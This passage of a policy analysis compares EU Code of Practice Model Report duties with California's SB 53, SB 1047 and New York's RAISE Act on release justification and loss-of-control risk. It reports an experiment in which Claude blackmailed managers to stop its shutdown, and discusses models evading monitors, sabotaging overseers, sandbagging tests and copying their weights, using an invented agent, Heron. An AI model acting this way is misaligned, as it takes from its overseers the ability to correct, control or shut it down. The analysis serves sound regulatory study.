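The developer next gives its risk estimates, comparing the model with its safeguards working to the model after testers have drawn out the most it can do. A large gap between the two means that the verdict depends heavily on the safeguards. For Heron, the AI Office would see that the model succeeds in 38% of evasion tests against a standard overseer and gets past the improved monitor in only 3% of attempts. These are different measurements, but together they show where the argument for release would fail if the monitor stopped working.

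The developer must report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, including unfavourable ones. It must explain how it ran and scored each test, how it elicited the model's abilities and, where possible, how the scores compare with those of humans. It must also describe the limitations of its safeguards and how it expects its models' capabilities and propensities to change over the next six months.

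For each relevant evaluation, the AI Office also receives at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that it can interpret the results for itself. Five samples are enough to show what a test looks like, but they are a poor way to find rare behaviour. Suppose a model tampers with its logs in 1% of test runs. The chance that five random runs include at least one case is

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9%

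If a model sabotages its overseers in one run in a hundred, the AI Office would need 299 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing an example. Missing rare behaviour matters more for misalignment than for most capabilities, because even this rate of sabotage could be very dangerous. The Code partly makes up for the small sample by requiring the developer to include any run that materially informs the understanding of a risk, but this depends on the developer noticing the sabotage and recognising its importance. The developer must also supply a sufficiently large number of further samples if the AI Office asks, which depends on the Office knowing to ask.

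Under Measure 7.4, the developer also includes any available reports from its independent evaluators and security reviewers, or explains why it had no outside evaluator. It must justify its choice of evaluator. Because of confidentiality agreements, the AI Office might not receive an outside report in full. However, the evaluators may tell the AI Office directly how much access and time they had, which would help it judge whether a test that found no problems was thorough.

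Finally, under Measure 7.5, the developer reports anything about the model that materially changes the wider risk landscape. One of the Code's examples is a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. Martino Lena notes that OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor reliably.

### Deadlines and updates

The developer doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to approve its Model Report before releasing the model, but the developer must supply the report on time and without redactions, except those that national security laws require.

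| Situation | What the developer must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary release | Give the AI Office the full Model Report | By the time the model goes on the market |
| Release with a permitted delay | Send an interim report, then the full one | Interim report without delay; full report up to 15 business days late |
| Deliberate change to a released model that undermines the justification | Repeat the full assessment and update the report | Before the changed model goes on the market |
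| Other grounds for an update | Update the report | Within a reasonable time |
| Model among the developer's most capable | Provide an updated report | At least every six months, with exceptions |
| Any update approved internally | Give the AI Office the new version | Within five business days |

The interim report contains the reasons for proceeding and the changes to the risk landscape, but need not include the test results. For up to three weeks, the AI Office may therefore have the developer's argument without most of the evidence, while the public is already using the model. Developers may use this delay only if the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes the delay but omits the AI Office's role in judging good faith, so a company that copied the wording might wrongly assume that it could make that judgement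 itself.

A developer must update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification for release. The clearest case is when a condition that the developer said would undermine the justification comes true. Other cases include new tools or further training that change what the model can do, better evaluation methods, and serious incidents or near misses.

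The incident may involve a similar model from another company. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that the AI Act required OpenAI to report its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Under the Code, a competitor whose justification assumed that a comparable model would stay inside its test environment would then have to ask whether that assumption was still reasonable.

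The six-monthly update catches gradual changes that no single event reveals. A developer can skip it if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable model will replace it on the market within a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk the developer has identified.

### Models that count as similarly safe

This last category exists to spare developers from repeating work on models that add no material risk. The developer compares the new model with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time. Besides meeting the conditions already described, the reference model must either predate the Code's publication or have gone through the full assessment and had its Model Report submitted to the AI Office.

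A new model is similarly safe to a reference model if three conditions hold. The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur. The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on simple benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities. The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to materially increase the risk.

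For the risk in question, a developer whose model qualifies can skip external evaluation before release and needn't give outside evaluators free access to the model afterwards. It also needn't publish a summary of the Model Report. It must still write the report, including the justification, and explain there why the model qualifies. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

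The exemption suits a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model. It is less reliable for assessing misalignment risk, because the required benchmarks measure only capabilities. Two models could score the same even if one was much more likely to deceive its overseers. The developer would have to account for that difference if it knew about it, but the exemption also removes the outside testing that might have found it.

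Small increases could also accumulate. The Code disregards minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk, and it doesn't expressly prohibit a developer from using one similarly safe model as the reference for the next. If each of five successive models scored one point higher than the last, the fifth would be five points above the original reference. The developer would have to allow a safety margin for uncertainty in each comparison. The AI Office could object that the total had become material, but only if someone added up the increases.

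### The risk of paper safety

Even a complete Model Report may do little for safety if the developer is mainly trying to produce a document. Engineers in other industries have had this problem with safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The justification under Measure 7.2 is much the same kind of document.

On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had drawn up the aircraft's safety case with a Ministry of Defence team, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser, according to the extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety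 case had missed the key dangers.

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the Nimrod's operators had no part in writing its safety case and that few of them knew it existed. The people responsible signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly dealt with. The inquiry blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, according to the summary reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

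Several of these faults could recur in a Model Report. Haddon-Cave criticised safety cases that were written to argue that an aircraft was safe rather than to find out what might make it unsafe. A developer writing a Model Report has usually already decided that it wants to release the model, and Measure 7.2 requires it to explain why the risks are acceptable. Haddon-Cave also found that military safety cases buried major hazards among trivial ones, and that auditors checked the process but neglected the substance. A developer could likewise submit hundreds of pages of test results under the right headings and leave the AI Office to find the result that matters. Earlier releases without catastrophe could encourage the same belief that the next model is safe anyway.

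Haddon-Cave nevertheless defended safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when properly used. He wanted the armed forces to keep them but write them in-house, make them shorter and involve the people who operate the equipment. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would concentrate on managing risk and stop assuming safety. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, according to *Nimrod Review: Statement by Mr Charles Haddon-Cave QC* (2009). ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, still uses safety cases, and an appendix to its guide on them lists the shortcomings the Nimrod inquiry found.

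This is good evidence that experienced regulators think the method is worth repairing, though it doesn't measure how many accidents safety cases prevent. The Code contains some of the repairs. A developer must state when its justification would fail, which requires it to think about how it could be wrong. It must also describe its decision, so it would have to account for something like the PowerPoint session. The duty to update the report should also make it harder to ignore once it is written.

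The aircraft had an obvious hazard, fuel next to a hot pipe, that a competent engineer could have found by inspection. No comparable inspection can establish that an AI model has no hidden tendency to resist control. METR's template requires a safety case against sabotage for models that can greatly speed up AI research, but METR acknowledges that methods for writing and criticising such cases are limited, especially for misaligned systems. A diligent developer could therefore write a clear, honest Model Report that still missed the main danger.

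The AI Office may still have to rely on these documents. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic ...* reported that European authorities still had no hands-on access to frontier models. OpenAI had offered access to one of its cybersecurity models, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no agreement. Regulators who can't test a model themselves need the developer's written evidence, but they also can't easily tell what it leaves out.

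### What the public can read

Outsiders could help find such omissions, but the Code gives them much less information. Under Measure 10.2, a signatory publishes a summary of its Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The signatory may remove details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. It need not include the justification, the conditions under which the justification would fail, or the account of the decision, so readers may learn the result without seeing the argument for it.

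CSET (2025) criticised this arrangement for significantly reducing public scrutiny. Some secrecy may be justified, because a full report could explain how to defeat a monitor, and a developer may be more candid if its competitors can't read what it writes. These reasons are strongest for technical details, and give little reason to withhold a sentence such as "the justification would no longer hold if the monitor caught fewer than 95% of attempts".

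The Code does not prevent a developer from publishing its full Model Report, and Measure 7.7 mentions a public link as one way to give the AI Office access. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*, Christoph (2026) expected companies to begin preparing the first Model Reports in spring 2026. In *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, Daws (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had outlined how its work fits the Code, but a general outline can't replace the argument for a specific model. Searches found no full public Model Report, although a signatory may have published one without attracting attention.

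## What California's SB 53 requires a developer to state

SB 53 requires a developer to publish most of what it must write, but doesn't require an argument for release. Under the Code, a signatory gives its argument for release to the AI Office and may publish very little of it.

The Act as signed, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), adds a chapter to the state's Business and Professions Code that begins at section 22757.10. Four of its duties bear on a release verdict:

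- A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it.
- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model.
- A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.
- No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

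Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, in most cases within 15 days of discovering them.

### Publishing a framework and following it

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing its approach to ten matters. Three of them shape a release decision: how the company defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests models against them, how it applies safeguards based on the results, and how it reviews the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. The others include how it uses outside assessors, secures unreleased model weights (the numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs) and manages risks from internal use.

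SB 53's duty to describe an approach is fairly light. A developer must explain how it arrives at its thresholds but needn't justify where it sets them, whereas the Code requires measurable tiers and a justification of how they keep risk acceptable. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025), describes the duty as explaining "whether and how" a developer manages catastrophic risk. On that reading, a company could address the item on outside assessors by saying that it doesn't use any.

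The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days. SB 53 does not require it to publish a justification for releasing a particular model.

The 30 days allowed for publishing a changed framework could let a developer release a model under a risk ceiling the public hasn't seen. Suppose that the developer of Heron, the invented coding agent, raised its ceiling for oversight evasion from 36% to 40% on 1 March and released Heron, which scored 38%, on 5 March. It could wait until 31 March to publish the new ceiling and its reasons for the change. Until then, the public would have a report on Heron based on an unpublished framework. The Attorney General might argue that on 5 March the developer still had to comply with the version it had published, but the statute doesn't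 settle whether that is so.

### What the transparency report must contain

A developer must publish its transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides that a modification is substantial enough to require a report. Deploying a model means making it available to third parties, except when the access is mainly for testing, so internal use doesn't trigger the duty either.

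| Required content | Who must include it |
|---|---|
| The developer's website and a way for people to contact it | Every frontier developer |
| The model's release date | Every frontier developer |
| The languages and types of output it supports | Every frontier developer |
| Its intended uses and any general restrictions or conditions on use | Every frontier developer |
| A summary of the catastrophic-risk assessments made under the framework | Large frontier developers only |
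| A summary of the results of those assessments | Large frontier developers only |
| A summary of how far third-party evaluators were involved | Large frontier developers only |
| A summary of other steps taken to fulfil the framework for this model | Large frontier developers only |

The items required of every developer would fit on an ordinary product page. The last four resemble the contents of a system card, and the statute accepts a system card or model card that contains them. It sets no minimum length or level of detail for the summaries, and only encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice. A developer that used no third-party evaluators could satisfy the item about them by saying so.

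A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Because a transparency report only summarizes risk information, a developer could leave out its monitor's failure rate without having to disclose the omission under the redaction rule.

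### Summaries of internal use

A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. SB 53 requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule in writing.

The wording implies that an assessment exists but does not require one. However, the developer's framework must describe how it assesses the risks of internal use, and the developer must follow that description. A company that promised quarterly assessments in its framework and carried out none would have nothing to summarise, but it would be breaching the framework.

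The public can't read these summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. An earlier version of the bill required public disclosure of internal-use assessments, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but legislators removed this to address opponents' concerns. The statute expressly lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the Legislature, the Governor and the federal government. That provision doesn't mention the internal-use summaries, so it is unclear who outside the office would act on one.

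### The ban on false and misleading statements

SB 53 forbids every frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not misrepresent whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. The ban appears to cover blog posts and interviews as well as system cards, because it isn't limited to the documents the statute requires.

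SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements has an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If Heron's developer wrote that its monitor caught 97% of evasion attempts when its own records showed 79%, it could hardly claim either. "The remaining risk is low" is more difficult to test because it expresses a judgement. The exception would protect a developer that reasonably believed the risk was low, even if Heron later caused a disaster. A developer that had privately estimated a 10% annual chance of catastrophe would struggle to show good faith. One that sincerely believed the risk was low but had barely tested the model would struggle to show that its belief was reasonable.

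The exception therefore gives a developer a strong incentive to have evidence for any verdict it publishes, even though SB 53 doesn't require it to publish that evidence in full. The exception also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to recommend publishing no verdict, because a list of test scores that isn't misleading carries less legal risk than the sentence "we consider this model safe to release".

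### No duty to find the risk acceptable

SB 53 does not require a developer to conclude that a model's risks are acceptable, nor does it forbid the release of a model with unacceptable risks. More generally, according to the committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures.

Two clauses in SB 53 come close to requiring a developer to state that it accepts a model's risk. The first requires the framework to describe how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy". This implies that somebody makes a decision, but doesn't specify what the decision should depend on. The second requires the transparency report to summarise the results of the risk assessments. Since the framework has to define capability thresholds, those results will normally include whether the model reached one, for example "Heron exceeded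 our threshold for oversight evasion". A developer could publish that result without also stating that "the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable".

In an extreme case, a developer could write that it saw a 10% chance each year of its model contributing to more than 50 deaths but was releasing it anyway. The statement would comply with SB 53 if the estimate was honest and the framework allowed the release. Companies are unlikely to write this, because customers, investors and politicians would react, as would the courts if anyone were hurt. The Act leaves duties under other laws intact, so a developer may still face a negligence claim, though people usually bring such claims after the harm has happened.

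SB 53's operative sections contain no duty of due care, and the Legislature seems to have known it was leaving one out. It wrote in its findings that the Act is meant to create more transparency, but that collective safety will also depend on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks.

### How a framework can supply the missing rule

SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework and allows a civil penalty if it does not. A developer that promises in its framework not to release certain models is therefore legally bound by that promise for as long as it remains in the framework.

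Whether a release is lawful depends on the wording of the developer's framework. Suppose Heron's framework says, "We will not deploy a model that scores above 36% on the oversight-evasion test unless our monitor catches at least 90% of attempts after a 5-point deduction." If the developer releases Heron with a monitor that catches 93%, or 88% after the deduction, it has broken the law. If the framework instead says, "We take the results of our oversight-evasion tests into account when making deployment decisions," the same release is lawful as long as someone looked at the results. A marginal-risk clause could also make the release lawful, since a developer that invokes an exception in its own framework may be complying with that framework.

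SB 53 gives developers a reason to avoid precise commitments, because a company that sets a clear limit and misses it now risks a penalty as well as embarrassment. A competitor with a vaguer framework risks much less. Developers can also change a limit before it becomes inconvenient, but they must publish their reasons.

The Code, by contrast, requires measurable tiers. If a company publishes one framework to satisfy both the Code and SB 53, California's Attorney General could enforce criteria that the company adopted voluntarily for the EU's AI Office. The company can avoid this by writing separate documents, because the duty to comply covers only the framework that SB 53 requires. The ban on misleading statements would still apply to a stricter promise in another policy, but breaking that promise would not in itself breach the framework.

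### SB 1047 and the test of unreasonable risk

California almost adopted a different approach in SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which both houses of the legislature passed in August 2024. Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill and later wrote SB 53. SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, along with some expensive modifications of them. It would have barred developers from releasing such a model, or using it for much beyond training and evaluation, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties and at least $500 million of damage through specified routes.

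The bill also required developers to send the Attorney General a statement that came close to a written release verdict. It was due within 30 days of first using or releasing a model, and every year afterwards, and had to be signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement had to assess the nature and magnitude of the critical harms the model might reasonably cause, and the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent them even if everyone followed it. The signer also had to describe how they had checked that the company was complying, including which materials they had reviewed.

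An earlier draft would have relied even more on the developer's judgement. The California Legislature's text of April 2024 provided for a developer to determine whether it could make a "positive safety determination" about a model. An amendment apparently changed the bill from requiring this step to authorising it, and the duties in the final text do not include the phrase.

SB 1047 didn't define "unreasonable", but it listed factors relevant to whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it investigated and managed the risks. None was conclusive. Zvi pointed out in *Guide to SB 1047* that reasonable care is the default standard in common law and doesn't require a developer to prevent every harm.

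SB 1047's "unreasonable" is no more precise than the Code's "acceptable", but a court could have decided for itself that a risk was unreasonable. Under the Code, the developer defines acceptable risk, and the AI Office has to show that the definition is inadequate. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have argued that Heron's 36% ceiling was too high, or that other companies used better monitors. Under SB 53, he can argue only that the developer departed from its own ceiling, failed to publish what the law requires, or misled people.

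SB 1047 would also have required the safety protocol to be objective and specific enough for a third party to readily check whether the developer had followed it. SB 53 has no such requirement, which is largely why a vague framework can satisfy it. SB 53 also does not expressly entitle the Attorney General to see an unredacted framework on request, as SB 1047 would have for the protocol.

### The veto and the narrower bill

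Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objection, in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even if no one was using the model in a high-risk setting. He said any solution had to be based on empirical evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

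In his veto message, Newsom wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe, that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. He did not say that unreasonable risk was the wrong test, but SB 53 dropped that test and kept the compute threshold, which still leaves out the smaller models that worried him. The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may then need further legislation. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the thresholds each year.

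Newsom had asked three academic and policy leaders to prepare a report on how California should govern the technology. They published it in June 2025. AGORA dates SB 53's proposal earlier, to 7 January, but the committee's analysis describes the amended bill as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations. Legislators narrowed the bill as it advanced by removing independent audits, which were to begin in 2030, and adding the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. By September, Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two technology industry groups, still opposed it.

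### New York's two versions of the RAISE Act

New York went further towards a standard, then retreated from it. The legislature passed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, that June. Its central provision prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and the developer also had to put appropriate safeguards in place before deployment. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, through certain weapons or autonomous criminal conduct. "Deploy" included the developer's own use of a model outside training and evaluation, so the prohibition also covered models used only in-house.

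This version set a limit on risk but didn't require the developer to declare that it had stayed within the limit. The developer had to describe how it tested for unreasonable risk and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, but it didn't have to sign a statement like SB 1047's. It also could not knowingly make false or materially misleading statements or omissions in the documents it produced. SB 53 doesn't mention omissions, though leaving out an important fact can make a statement misleading.

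Gounardes (2025) compared advanced AI without basic safeguards to a car with no seatbelts or airbags. The comparison fits the first version of his bill better than it fits SB 53, because SB 53 requires developers to publish a description of their approach to safety, and a carmaker can't comply with a seatbelt rule just by describing its approach to seatbelts.

AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) dates the act's enactment to 19 December 2025. The act was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which by that count was 19 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a replacement on 27 March. On a literal reading, New York's original ban on unreasonable risk may therefore have been in force for about a week.

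The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier text and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the ban on deployment at unreasonable risk and brings the law closer to SB 53, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports. The transparency report, the redaction rules, the ban on misleading statements and the definitions of catastrophic risk are almost word for word those of SB 53.

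| Text | Does it forbid release because of risk? | Must the developer state its view of the remaining risk? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Yes, in a signed statement to the Attorney General |
| RAISE Act, first version | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No, but it must keep records of its tests |
| SB 53 | No, unless the developer's own framework does | No, only summaries of assessments and their results |
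| RAISE Act, final version | No, unless the developer's own framework does | No, only summaries of assessments and their results |

New York added a requirement that a framework describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, which may make it harder to satisfy the law with generalities. It also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law, and developers need the office's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries.

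A large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. New York can therefore forbid a release if the developer hasn't filed or paid, but not because the model is too risky. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, but doesn't have to mention the model's dangers.

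The new office's power to make rules could prove more important, because the office can consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. It might therefore be able to require developers to publish a reasoned judgment on whether the remaining risk is acceptable, without a new statute. It probably couldn't use this power to restore the ban on release, because a ban is not a reporting or publication requirement.

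*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill drafted in July, would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law on transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Under the bill, licensed outside bodies would assess whether the largest developers' frameworks and practices are adequate for "achieving acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". That would bring the idea of acceptability into American law, with someone other than the developer judging it.

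### Whether disclosure is enough

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), experts Newsom consulted, make the best case for California's approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They took no position on any particular bill, but argued that policy should start from what is known, and that too little is known about frontier AI. Companies hadn't agreed on what to disclose, and there was no rigorous science of evaluating models. In these conditions, rules that generate evidence are valuable in themselves. Published information helps consumers and the public make decisions, helps careful companies get credit for their work, and informs later laws.

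By this argument, a legislature shouldn't set a limit for releasing models if nobody can measure whether a model meets it. A badly chosen limit might keep useful models off the market or, worse, give official approval to dangerous ones. Requiring disclosure carries less of this risk and draws on developers' knowledge of their own models.

Bommasani and colleagues recommended whistleblower protection, reporting of harmful incidents and third-party evaluation alongside disclosure, an approach they called "trust but verify". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* quotes their view that transparency and independent risk assessment are both essential to align commercial incentives with public welfare, and notes that neither California's nor New York's final law requires third-party audits. SB 53 implements much of the report, including the whistleblower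 and incident provisions, but it does not require third-party evaluation, which would test a developer's claims most directly.

Waiting for better evidence is also risky. The same report warns that some harms from powerful AI could be irreversible and that early policy choices tend to persist, so a disclosure law intended as a first step may become permanent. Disclosure also works best when the people at risk can act on what they read. Customers who dislike a system card can choose another model, but an attack that the model made possible could kill people who never used it.

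The lack of evidence is a stronger objection to a numerical limit than to a test of unreasonable risk. Courts apply reasonable care to new technologies without first agreeing on a number, by asking what a careful company would have done with the knowledge it had. However, developers might not learn where the limit was until someone sued them. Gounardes's comparison also has a weakness here, because engineers know how to build and test a seatbelt, but nobody has a similarly proven safeguard against a model that evades human control. A court would therefore have less to compare a developer's precautions with.

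None of this explains why SB 53 doesn't require developers to state their own judgment of the risk. A legislature that can't set a threshold for acceptable risk can still require a company to say whether it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and why. This requirement wouldn't forbid any releases. It would also show how each company reasons from its test results to a decision, which is the kind of evidence Bommasani and colleagues wanted.

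## Where loss of control and misalignment appear in the two texts

Every signatory of the Code must decide whether the risk of losing control of its model is acceptable. The Code treats misalignment as a possible cause of that risk and doesn't require a separate conclusion about it. SB 53 doesn't mention misalignment. It treats a model's evading control as a catastrophic risk only if this could cause mass casualties or very large property damage, though developers must also report any loss of control that causes death or bodily injury.

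### How the Code defines loss of control

Appendix 1.4 of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably

 direct, modify, or shut down a model". Losing any one of these abilities is enough, so the definition would apply if a company could still switch a model off but could no longer reliably retrain it. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. But the AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, so the developer still has to consider what harm might follow.

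The Code then lists possible causes, including misalignment with human intent or values, deception, power-seeking, a model's resistance to having its goals changed, self-replication, and building or improving other AI models. The risk "may emerge" from these causes, so a developer can't rule out loss of control just by showing that its model is well aligned.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which misalignment interfered with control. Anthropic placed Claude in a simulated company, gave it a broad goal such as promoting American industrial competitiveness, and let it read emails showing that managers planned to shut it down. Claude threatened to disclose personal information from the emails unless they cancelled the shutdown. It had identified its goal correctly but pursued it by blackmail, which no reasonable user would have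 intended. A threat like this could stop people from shutting a system down even when the off switch still works.

Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of systemic risk, separating capabilities from propensities. The capabilities include operating autonomously, planning over long periods, evading human oversight and recognising an evaluation. The propensities include misalignment with human intent and, listed separately, misalignment with human values. An agent that faithfully carries out a fraudster's instructions is aligned with its user's intent but not with wider human values. An agent that deletes a customer's files because it misread a request has the opposite problem. Other entries cover lawlessness, power-seeking and collusion with other AI systems.

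The Code's security rules go further and treat a model as a possible adversary. The glossary includes AI models among "insider threats", alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies. Appendix 4.4 requires developers to protect against sabotage by models and against models copying their own weights out of secure storage. Measures include running models in sandboxes and checking training data for signs of tampering. Developers must take such precautions whether or not they believe the model is misaligned, unless it is less capable than a model that anyone can download.

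A provider that hasn't signed the Code has no list of specified risks. Article 55 of the AI Act requires it to assess possible systemic risks "including their sources", but leaves the provider to identify them. Recital 110, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* reproduces, offers some guidance through examples, including models that copy themselves or train other models. A non-signatory that ignored loss of control would therefore have a weak case, but it would be disputing the meaning of the Act rather than breaking an explicit promise.

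### Accepting the risk because the model is weak

A signatory uses risk tiers to decide whether the risk of loss of control is acceptable. These tiers must refer to the model's capabilities but need not refer to its propensities. A signatory might therefore try to accept the risk solely because its model is too weak to escape control.

Suppose a developer's tier begins at a 50% success rate in evading a standard overseer, and its new model, Wren, succeeds 5% of the time. The developer reasons that even a hostile Wren couldn't escape, and accepts the risk without judging whether Wren is hostile. Measure 4.1 allows this argument, and the argument is sensible. A model's motives matter little if it can't act on them, and the developer doesn't have to rely on measurements of propensity, which are less reliable.

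But Wren's score is evidence of weakness only if Wren performed as well as it could. Appendix 3.2 requires testers to minimise the risk of deception during tests. Under the Code's glossary, deception includes detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming. The argument from weakness therefore depends on an assumption about how Wren behaves. The developer can partly avoid this problem by fine-tuning Wren to do well on the test, a method the Code suggests. If Wren still scores 5% after training that should have brought out any hidden ability, it probably lacks the ability.

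Alignment can also affect the decision through the safety margin, which has to allow for uncertainty about the sources of risk. Appendix 1.3 lists misalignment as one of these sources, so the AI Office could argue that a developer that knows nothing about its model's alignment should leave a larger margin. This would rarely change the result for a model as far below the tier as Wren.

The Code is less clear about how much evidence on alignment the developer must collect. Measure 3.2 requires tests of a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Read literally, "and/or" lets a developer test capabilities alone. However, the tests must be appropriate for the risk and include open-ended testing that could reveal unexpected behaviour. A developer that never checked whether its model tends to deceive people would struggle to call its tests appropriate for a risk that deception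 can cause. Christoph Winter, who edits a legal commentary on this part of the AI Act, told the Institute for Law & AI that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation", which is also true of this clause in the Code.

Measure 7.1 is firmer because it requires the Model Report to cover propensities as well as capabilities. Wren's developer therefore has to write something about the model's tendencies, though only at a high level. Measure 7.3 adds the relevant test results and the limitations of the safeguards. The Code's example of a limitation is that training on examples of bad behaviour can make later instances harder to detect. A developer that trained a model not to deceive its overseers would have to consider whether the training had only made the deception harder to detect.

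A developer can therefore accept the risk of loss of control without concluding that its model is aligned, but it must report evidence about alignment and weigh it in its decision. If tests showed that Wren repeatedly tried and failed to disable its overseer, the developer would have to consider this even though Wren was nowhere near the tier.

The gap matters more for a model that could do real damage. Heron, the invented coding agent, gets past its improved monitor in 3% of attempts. Suppose that Heron carries out 10 million tasks a year and tries to evade oversight in one task in 100,000:

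10,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 3% = 3 successful evasions a year

If Heron tried in one task in 1,000, there would be 300. Its score on the oversight-evasion test would be 38% in both cases, so both versions would get the same tier if tiers were based only on capabilities. The developer's separate estimate of the probability of harm should differ greatly between them, but only if the developer measures how often Heron tries.

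Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Code's process for assessing AI agents comparatively comprehensive, but they think its safeguards work better against isolated harmful actions than against subtle misalignment. A filter can block a single dangerous request, but it may miss an agent that gradually adopts a harmful strategy over a long task. If they are right, developers following the Code will often be able to identify misalignment but not reliably reduce it.

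### What SB 53 covers

SB 53 contains no definition of loss of control. The California Legislature used the phrase in its findings, where it listed loss of control with hacking and biological attacks as a possible catastrophic risk. The nearest equivalent to a definition is part of the meaning of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

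- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

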